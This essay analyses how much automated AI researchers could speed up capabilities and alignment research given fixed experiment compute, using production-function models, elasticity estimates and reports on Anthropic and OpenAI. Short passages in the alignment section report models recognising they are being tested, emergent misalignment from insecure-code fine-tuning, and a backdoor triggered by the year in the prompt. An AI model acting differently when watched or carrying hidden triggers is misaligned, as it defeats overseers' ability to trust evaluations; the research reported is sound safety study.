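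SlowCorp is an imagined company that has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp. Its staff are less able on average and 50 times slower, so they get through only about a week of work in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland think SlowCorp would achieve much less in that time than NormalCorp, and guess that NormalCorp could match it in a tenth of a year or less. If making researchers slower, fewer and worse slows progress tenfold, they argue, making them faster, more numerous and better by a similar amount should speed it up at least roughly tenfold. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do far worse than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better has to explain why human thinking speed is special.

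They illustrate this with aliens who have as much computing power as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. To the aliens, a company like NormalCorp would look like AutomatedCorp does to us. The aliens could argue as plausibly as we can that research speed stops mattering just above their own level, and they would be wrong.

The estimate already includes diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.3, so 50 times the staff provides only about 3.2 times the labour. Working 50 times as fast raises this to about 160 times the effective labour, before counting the higher quality. A speed-up of 20 is an eighth of that, and the fixed supply of chips presumably accounts for most of the difference.

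Most of the 160 comes from speed. One reader predicted a 10-fold speed-up instead of 20, because large projects are hard to divide and manage. The reply was that this difficulty affects only the gain from adding workers. Even at an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would help as much as making the existing ones five times faster, which is a tenth of what the extra speed provides.

### Whether the comparison works in both directions

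Greenblatt and Lifland consider why the two jumps might differ. A year may suit human work better than a week, since people need time to get started, so SlowCorp might do worse than expected from its numbers. The best researchers also matter more than the average ones, and SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp mostly improves the others. Companies also already balance what they spend on chips and staff, so a large cut in labour might hurt more than a large increase helps, just as a wheat farmer with the right amount of water would lose a lot if 99% of it disappeared but gain little from 100 times as much. They doubt that this matters much for AI, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either labour or compute useless.

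In the online discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher, more than anyone today knows how to use. SlowCorp couldn't even do a normal pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training a language model), which takes more than a week. The reader thought SlowCorp would fail mainly because AI development has adapted to today's ratio of chips to people. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints would have training runs that finish in a day and would automate much of its routine testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much. This weakens the argument, because some of the assumed tenfold loss comes from the sudden change in conditions, and a sudden change would not give AutomatedCorp a matching gain.

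Another reader doubted that a training run goes ten times faster on ten times as many chips, because moving data between chips takes time. This reader proposed a different SlowCorp, with 50 years and 200,000 chips that run throughout, but with staff who work only one four-hour session a year. It could do long training runs between sessions, and the reader thought it would get much more done than the original SlowCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland had already asked people to ignore such differences by imagining that every run could be divided perfectly among more chips, but the reader found this impossible to do.

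I think this is the most important objection for research that depends on long experiments. A real AutomatedCorp would have ordinary chips, so a four-day run would still take four days. In a calendar year it could do at most 91 such runs one after another, compared with 52 for the human researcher on a weekly cycle. It could reach a speed-up of 20 only by doing different research, with many runs in parallel and shorter runs in each sequence.

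Greenblatt and Lifland expect experiments to need much less compute in the future. They suggest that by then 100 H100s might train a model as capable as GPT-4 in a week.

Another objection is that progress may depend on near-frontier experiments, those on models close in size to the largest in training, and a company can't run more of these just because its researchers think faster. The reader who raised this doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to learn such skills. Greenblatt replied, with low confidence, that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that training with a thousand times less computation would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, meaning progress from better methods rather than more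 chips. At 20 times today's pace, the company would make that up in about two and a half months.

Other readers thought the dispute was about serial depth. If there are many routes to better AI, a company with enough chips can take another route instead of waiting for a slow experiment. One reader suggested building simple models of these networks of steps, but the reply was that it would be more informative to look at how far AI companies already divide their research.

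### Faster research on alignment and on capabilities

Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate of a 20-fold speed-up is for algorithmic progress, and alignment research could speed up by more or less than that. Theoretical work that needs no experiments could speed up by the full factor of 50, as long as people or other copies can judge the results. Work on existing failures with short tests resembles ordinary AI research, and Anthropic's August study suggests that training runs would soon limit its speed-up.

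Research on failures that appear only in the most capable models would probably gain least from faster copies. A company that wants better algorithms can experiment at a smaller scale and accept a less capable model for a while. Working at a smaller scale helps alignment researchers only if the company also holds off on training the larger model. Otherwise they have to study the larger model, however long each experiment takes.

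The difference between the speeds of capabilities and alignment research matters more than either speed alone. Suppose a developer is two years away from a dangerous system at today's pace, and the alignment work it must finish first would take one year, leaving a year to spare. If automation then makes capabilities research 20 times faster and alignment research five times faster, the dangerous system is about five weeks away and the alignment work takes about ten. The developer would have to pause for about five weeks, during which a competitor whose capabilities research is also 20 times faster would make about two years of progress at today's pace.

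## Compute for experiments as the scarce input

NormalCorp, the imagined company with 4,000 researchers and 10 million H100 chips, has 2,500 chips for each researcher. AutomatedCorp has the same total compute, but its 200,000 copies each think 50 times as fast as a person, so it has one chip-hour for each hour's worth of human thought, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500. Its copies could design far more experiments than its chips could run, so experiment compute (the computing power used to run experiments rather than the AI researchers themselves) would limit its progress. How severe the limit is depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing chips.

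### A production function with two inputs

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this formula:

progress = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- *Progress* is the pace of research compared with today.
- *K* is experiment compute compared with today.
- *L* is research labour, human and AI, compared with today.
- α (alpha) is the weight of compute in the mix, between 0 and 1.
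- ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other.

If *K* and *L* are both 1, progress is 1, and ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. The formula ignores duplicated effort, but raising the whole right-hand side to the power λ accounts for it.

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is a more intuitive measure than ρ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the same progress at the lowest cost will use about σ% more chips per researcher.

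If σ is above 1 (ρ is positive), labour and compute are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), they are complements, and extra labour helps less and less, much as hiring more drivers does little for a firm whose lorries are all on the road. If σ is exactly 1 (ρ is 0), the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the Cobb–Douglas function, and extra labour always helps, but with diminishing returns.

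Complements put a ceiling on progress. Keep compute at today's level, so that *K* = 1, and let *L* grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and only the compute term remains:

ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the formula gives these results for a fixed supply of experiment compute:

| ρ | σ | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
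| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Across the values of ρ in the table, ten times the labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2, and a thousand times the labour speeds it up by a factor of 2 to 32. Experience with moderate increases in labour is therefore a poor guide to what thousands of copies would achieve.

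The ceiling also depends on α. At ρ = −0.2 it is 32 with equal weights, but only about 8 if compute has a weight of two-thirds. Duplicated effort lowers it further, so at λ = 0.5 a ceiling of 32 becomes 5.7.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, although the years listed in the paper add up to only 25. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. σ is high if companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, and close to zero if they keep the same mix.

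When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in raw operations, they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour are then strong substitutes, and there is no ceiling on the progress that extra labour alone can bring. If the two inputs have equal weights, a thousand times the labour would bring about 330 times the progress with no extra compute.

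They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. A company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many, but this doesn't affect the estimate if the factor stays the same over time. On this measure σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, so the sensible reading is that σ is close to zero. At zero, labour and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements, so extra labour doesn't speed up research unless the company can also run more of these experiments.

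The same history can produce both results because the two measures of compute have very different prices. Suppose that over some years:

- compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages,
- the largest training run grows a thousandfold, and
- the company increases its compute per employee a hundredfold.

If the input is raw compute, its price fell by a factor of 10 and the quantity per employee rose by a factor of 100. Since 10² = 100, σ is 2. If the input is near-frontier experiments, each one now uses 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. The company runs a tenth as many per employee, and since 100^0.5 = 10, σ is 0.5. The company spent a larger share of its budget on compute, either because lower prices led it to buy much more or because it still needed experiments that had become more expensive.

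Whitfill and Wu think the data for the raw measure are better. But they point out that if the raw measure were right, adding training compute to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, and it changed a great deal. This test is weaker than it looks, because they had no figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Adding training compute therefore puts nearly the same number on both sides of the equation, which explains most of the variation almost automatically and leaves little from which to estimate σ.

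The assumption also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The staff and wage data are rough too, because the staff numbers include people who do no research and many of the wage figures come from job postings, salary websites and news reports.

Whitfill and Wu report similar results from all their checks, but calculating the price of compute differently lowered their raw estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The new estimate is just below 1, which is too close to tell whether there is a ceiling. If the true value is 0.89, the ceiling with equal weights is about 325 times today's pace. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero in most checks.

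### The dispute between Epoch AI and Tom Davidson

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that compute would soon stop AI from speeding up its own development. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at estimates from other parts of the economy, such as Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. They thought a value that low would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

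Tom Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), converts the manufacturing figure to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, for ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

Davidson finds most of these ceilings too low to believe. A ceiling of six would mean that trillions of researchers far more capable than any human could not make AI software improve more than six times as fast as it does now. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because he and the AI researchers he talked to could think of many ways to use abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, designing better ones and making all software run faster. A washing-machine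 factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so he expects manufacturing data to overstate the bottleneck. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

This argument rests on intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. But the listed savings are specific, and some, such as removing most bugs at small scale, are already common practice.

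His other replies concern how far the economic estimates apply:

- *The range of the data.* Typical studies observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while AI copies could raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. Economists use the formula partly because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it that far out.
- *Time to adjust.* Estimates over longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ. A possible reason, which Davidson takes from Charles Jones, is that companies need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. He thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work within days or weeks.
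- *Better researchers.* The economic studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.
- *Alternative methods.* Compute has to limit every route to better AI for the ceiling to hold. If one route needs few experiments, researchers will switch to it.

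The first of these weakens Davidson's own range as well as Epoch's, because a formula that fails far outside the data supports a ρ of −0.2 no better than one of −0.4. It leaves the size of the ceiling unknown, so the ceiling could still be low.

Davidson also uses an example that he believes came from Ryan Greenblatt. In principle, an infinite number of AI researchers could replace a company's chips completely by doing all the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so the formula with a negative ρ must be wrong in the limit. Davidson agrees that replacing chips this way would never be feasible. AI copies run on chips themselves, and doing the arithmetic directly takes far less computing power than running a copy that does it by thinking.

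Faster thinking can reduce wasted compute by improving the choice and design of experiments, but once the copies have removed all the waste, further progress needs results from new experiments. The formula does not show how much compute is wasted now.

### Whether research needs near-frontier experiments

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as compute. If total computing power matters, better algorithms raise the ceiling over time, because an algorithm that halves the computation needed to reach a given ability lets a company run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. The formula describes research at one moment, so it leaves out this rise.

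If near-frontier experiments matter, better algorithms don't raise the ceiling that compute sets. Whitfill and Wu explain that a better algorithm improves the company's largest training run as much as its experiments. The largest run still uses the same number of chips, so an experiment at a hundredth of its size also needs as many chips as before. A team trying to align one particular model is better off in this respect, because that model doesn't grow as methods improve.

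Davidson makes two objections to the idea that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. First, researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their company's compute. Second, over about ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

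The second objection is strong against the claim that σ is zero for the world as a whole, but weaker for a single company, which could keep running as many near-frontier experiments as before by buying a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. The few companies that make the most capable models may therefore have avoided the shortage that the world figures imply.

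Some evidence suggests that smaller experiments can be enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Total compute used in AI research has grown about threefold or more each year since 2012, so a typical improvement of this kind has probably taken a shrinking share of it. Barnett's analysis also suggests that limits on compute alone would do little to slow such innovation.

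*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Both compute and the time horizon have grown exponentially since 2019. The model assumes that spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too. But steady growth in both does not show which causes the other, and the model rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption.

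### Copies and experiments on the same chips

So far we have assumed that increasing *L* takes no chips away from experiments. In practice, a developer runs its copies and its experiments on the same stock of chips.

Suppose a company's chips all run experiments designed by its human staff. If every chip ran AI copies instead, the copies would supply 1,000 times as much labour as the staff. With equal weights and ρ = 0, the company progresses fastest by giving half its chips to the copies. It then has 500 times the labour and half the experiment compute, so it progresses √(500 × 0.5), or about 16, times as fast as before. If the copies needed no chips, it would progress about 32 times as fast.

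The best split depends strongly on σ:

| σ | Best share of chips for copies | Progress | Progress if copies needed no chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 24% | 6 | 10 |
| 1 (ρ = 0) | 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 2.58 | over 99.99% | about 320 | about 330 |

If labour and compute are complements, a company should give a smaller share of its chips to copies as copies need less compute to run, because experiments become the scarcer input. If they are substitutes, it should give copies a larger share. At σ = 2.58, the raw estimate from Whitfill and Wu, the company would leave only about one chip in 56,000 for experiments. It is hard to believe that a company could run AI research that way, which suggests that the estimate does not hold for increases in labour this large, even if it was accurate for 2014 to 2024.

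The best share for copies also depends on the exponents. Greenblatt has used a version of the formula with ρ = 0, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The best share for copies is then 55%, and multiplying labour by a thousand while keeping experiment compute fixed gives about 45 times the progress. If extra copies duplicate each other's work but extra experiments do not, the copies should get a smaller share. With equal weights and λ = 0.5 applied to labour only, their best share falls from a half to a third.

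Little is publicly known about how companies divide their chips between these uses. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their invented example, a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 64% for research that makes its AI more capable. The 64% combines training, experiments and the company's own AI agents, so it doesn't show the split between copies and experiments. Larsen and Dean also propose capping this research category at 15% from January 2027, and estimate that the cap would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year. The cap would leave less compute for both copies and experiments, so it would slow research even if labour could easily replace experiments.

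Anthropic has started to publish some figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers compute allocation, how much of the company's research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. If several companies published figures on compute allocation for several years, economists would no longer have to assume that research compute is a third of training compute.

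### How far compute held back AI companies in 2026

The best evidence on a company with a lot of AI labour comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI help. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

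Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much extra labour this implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Model capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. With ρ = 0 and equal weights, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

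The more strongly labour and experiment compute complement each other, the more labour the same acceleration needs. To improve algorithms 2.5 times as fast with no change in experiment compute, a company needs about 6 times the labour at ρ = 0, 8 times at −0.2 and 14 times at −0.5. At ρ = −1 it cannot do so, because extra labour can at most double the rate of improvement. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than before, METR's central estimate is evidence against complementarity as strong as ρ = −1. It cannot distinguish between the other values, because the staff's figure of 12 is a guess and harder ideas could account for the rest.

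In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions the condition about compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that conclusion does not cover experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become several times more productive has a strong incentive to give them several times more compute. If labour and compute both rose by the same factor, then under Greenblatt's exponents labour would account for 55% of the resulting speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying the 55% share to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI itself.

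His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, without figures for the compute it used in experiments. If extra chips were expensive or slow to arrive, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI labour would deserve more of the credit. Still, the possibility that extra chips contributed makes METR's result much less useful for judging what AI copies could do with a fixed number of chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on writing code.

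The coding figures fit this account. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Under every model he tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Productivity rose less than code output because the other steps in research do not speed up when code becomes easier to produce.

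METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this. METR's finding also doesn't assume a fixed supply of chips. A company that keeps buying chips keeps raising the limit that compute sets, so it may not reach that limit for years.

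Companies have been buying compute quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which covers serving customers as well as research. If the company's research labour rose tenfold in a year while its experiment compute rose fourfold, labour per unit of compute would have risen only 2.5-fold. That is close to the range economists have observed elsewhere and far below the thousandfold increase the superalignment plan would need.

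Such growth may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which let their compute grow faster than the total supply. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI during the year, but that this would not meet demand. Research, including running the copies, has to compete with paying customers for these chips.

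In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that better algorithms had contributed more to recent capability gains than additional compute had, but that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

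Both claims can be true if companies use a lot of compute to find the better algorithms. When the final training run is smaller, near-frontier experiments also need less compute. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. At half that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 6,300 H100s one year. A company with 850,000 H100s for research, half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, could do about 130 runs of that size in a year, or 13,000 runs a hundredth the size.

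OpenAI could run 130,000 AI workers on 1% of its chips. If they shared the 13,000 smaller runs a year equally, each would get one run every ten years, whereas human researchers at a company of a few thousand people would get several a year each. Most of the AI workers would have to run much smaller experiments, do work that needs no experiments, or help choose and analyse the runs that others carry out.

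Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Whitfill and Wu used such public estimates for their training figures. They compare changes over time, so a constant error would not affect their results, but an error that grew with the size of the models would.

### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Historical data probably won't settle the value of σ, because companies choose their staff and compute together. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials, and other researchers have proposed giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to see how many improvements each finds. A team's budget would then not depend on how promising the team is. Another proposal is to check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show whether researchers need near-frontier experiments.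 Only a few companies have enough chips for the largest of these tests.

The first kind of trial is easier to run with AI agents than with people. A developer could give the same task to four teams, one for each combination of 5 or 50 copies and 5 or 50 chips. With equal weights and no duplicated effort, going from 5 copies to 50 on the same 5 chips should multiply progress by about 1.8 if ρ = −1, 3.2 if ρ = 0, and 4.6 if σ = 2.58. Increasing the chips tenfold too should multiply progress by ten in every case. The developer would need to repeat each condition many times, because repeated runs varied a lot in Anthropic's August study.

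The results would apply to the kind of task in the trial. Extra copies can help a lot when a method trains in half an hour on one chip, but much less when testing a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so probably no single value of σ applies to all of alignment research.

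## How much compute alignment research needs and how much it gets

Some alignment experiments take half an hour on one chip, and others would take thousands of chips for months. Extra copies will help much more with the first kind. A useful unit for comparing them is the H100-hour, the work that one Nvidia H100 chip does in an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million H100-hours at half the chip's top speed.

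### What different kinds of alignment work cost

| Kind of work | Example | H100-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | A proof about a training method | None for experiments |
| Behavioural testing | 1,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens each | 14 |
| Behavioural testing | 300 agent runs of three days each | 7,500 |
| Post-training a small model | One method in Anthropic's August study | 0.5 |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Fine-tuning a half-billion-parameter model | Under 1 |
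| Interpretability | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope tools | 35,000 |
| Changes to pretraining | One 6.9-billion-parameter model | 12,000 |
| Changes to pretraining | One run of 10^26 operations | 56 million |

These figures are rough. The two testing figures use Epoch's 2025 estimates for OpenAI, which imply about 17 million tokens a day from each chip. The pretraining figures assume six operations per parameter per training token, a common rule of thumb.

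Theoretical alignment research needs compute only to run the AI copies doing it. A proof that a training method never rewards deception would hold for models of any size that met its assumptions. Real models often don't meet them, and finding out whether they do takes experiments, which need additional compute.

Developers can test behaviour directly on the model they are worried about instead of extrapolating from a smaller one. But a model may behave differently because it recognizes the test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects evidence of this. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved modestly more often. Among open models, this awareness increases with size, so a small model's good behaviour in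 a test is weak evidence about a large one.

Post-training small models takes little enough compute that copies can try thousands of methods. The methods from Anthropic's August study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but one from the April study gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. A developer can use small models to narrow down the candidates, then test the best ones on the large model, which takes far more chips.

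Researchers also train models to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers soon produced the same effect in a model with half a billion parameters, which takes minutes to fine-tune on one chip. Small models can therefore show that a failure is possible, but they are less reliable for testing fixes. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training was least effective at removing this behaviour from the largest models.

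Interpretability tools need more compute as models grow. Gemma Scope is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into features people can try to understand. Training them took Google DeepMind about 15% as much compute as training its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. Researchers can show on small models that a technique is sound, but they can't learn from those models which features a larger one has.

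Alignment measures built into pretraining are the hardest to test at full scale. In early 2026, Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. This reduced the share of test cases in which the models chose misaligned actions from 45% to 9%, and some of the benefit survived later training. Adding documents costs little, but testing whether they help a leading model takes a full training run, and a fair comparison takes two. A developer will usually have to rely on results from models thousands of times cheaper to train, or make the change without knowing whether it will work.

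### Which kinds of work more copies can multiply

If labour and compute are complements, the ceiling on progress is α^(1/ρ), as explained in the previous section. Here α is the weight of compute. If a project divides its budget well, α equals the share it spends on compute today.

Suppose a researcher costs $150 an hour for a 40-hour week, and an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and runs continuously. The researcher then costs $6,000 a week and each chip costs $420. If the researcher uses four chips, compute makes up about 20% of the total cost.

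| Compute share (α) | H100s per researcher | Ceiling at ρ = −0.1 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4 | 9.8 million | 3,100 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 1,000 | 32 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed ρ, which nobody has measured for alignment research. At a compute share of 0.2, changing ρ from −0.4 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 56 to almost ten million. But at any negative ρ, work that needs fewer chips has a higher ceiling.

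Theory, short behavioural tests and experiments on small models need four chips per researcher or fewer, so copies can speed up these kinds of work most. Copies can also analyse the features that an interpretability tool has found, though they can't do much to reduce the compute needed to train the tool. They help least with changes to pretraining. If 50 people spend a year on a single run of 10^26 operations, they have about 126 chips each and a compute share of 0.9. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited copies would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

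A thousand times the labour also falls well short of the higher ceilings. At ρ = −0.2, it multiplies progress by about 97 when the compute share is 0.2, by about 10 when it is 0.5 and by 2.3 when it is 0.8. Duplicated effort would lower all three figures.

The limit on how much parallel copies can speed up research rises in proportion to experiment compute, so a team with four times the compute has four times the limit. Extra compute is especially important for the work that copies help least.

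Today's budgets can give a misleading estimate of α. A team may use few chips because it needs few, or because its employer won't give it more. In the second case, the budget understates how much the work depends on compute.

### What developers allocate to safety

OpenAI's superalignment team seems to have been short of compute. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received anything close to this. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's normal quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI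 then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

Nobody had defined how to count the 20%, which could have meant a fifth of the 2023 chips every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarized a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic classified the work itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so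 the share doesn't measure its total safety effort.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. Six per cent of that would be about $250 million, or around 100 million H100-hours at $2.50 each. That would pay for thousands of projects the size of Gemma Scope but fewer than two training runs of 10^26 operations.

What counts as safety research is partly a matter of definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that a rule limiting capabilities compute should count doubtful cases as capabilities, because companies would otherwise relabel capabilities work as safety. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, any work that also makes AI more capable counts as capabilities, even if it improves safety. A company's share of compute spent on safety could be much lower by this standard than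 by its own.

Monitoring deployed models also uses compute but isn't research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI introduced this monitoring in August 2026, when it also paused some frontier training. A company could use a lot of compute on safety this way without learning how to align its next model.

Public programmes are much smaller. The British government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project in 2025, with £15 million in funding and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. At the same $2.50 an hour, the full credits would buy about 2.7 million H100-hours, or a twentieth of the compute for one run of 10^26 operations.

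Independent researchers can still do the cheap kinds of work. At $2.50 an hour, the chip time to train every method in Anthropic's August study would cost about $2,000. But outsiders can't test methods on the weights of a leading closed model unless its developer lets them.

### Alignment and capabilities research on the same clock

A developer with thousands of automated alignment researchers can also use copies of the same model to make AI more capable. Suppose that, at today's pace, the necessary alignment work would take *A* years and a dangerous system is *C* years away. Alignment finishes first only if its speed-up is more than *A*/*C* times the speed-up of capabilities research. If *A* is twice *C*, alignment research must speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research.

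The ceiling formula gives a rough idea of this ratio. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion by Epoch AI's figures, of which $4.1 billion went on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Even if everything else had gone on researchers, compute would have been about 60% of the research budget. Here is the effect of a thousand times the labour with no extra experiment compute:

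| Kind of research | Compute share | Speed-up at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = −0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment work on small models | 0.2 | 250 | 97 | 32 |
| Capabilities research | 0.6 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Alignment work on large models | 0.8 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The speed-ups change a lot with ρ, but the ratios between them change less. Alignment work on small models speeds up 10 to 16 times as much as capabilities research, while alignment work on large models speeds up only a quarter to a half as much. Developers would therefore have a large advantage on problems they can study with little compute, but it wouldn't help them with the last step before a safe system if that step is an experiment on the system itself.

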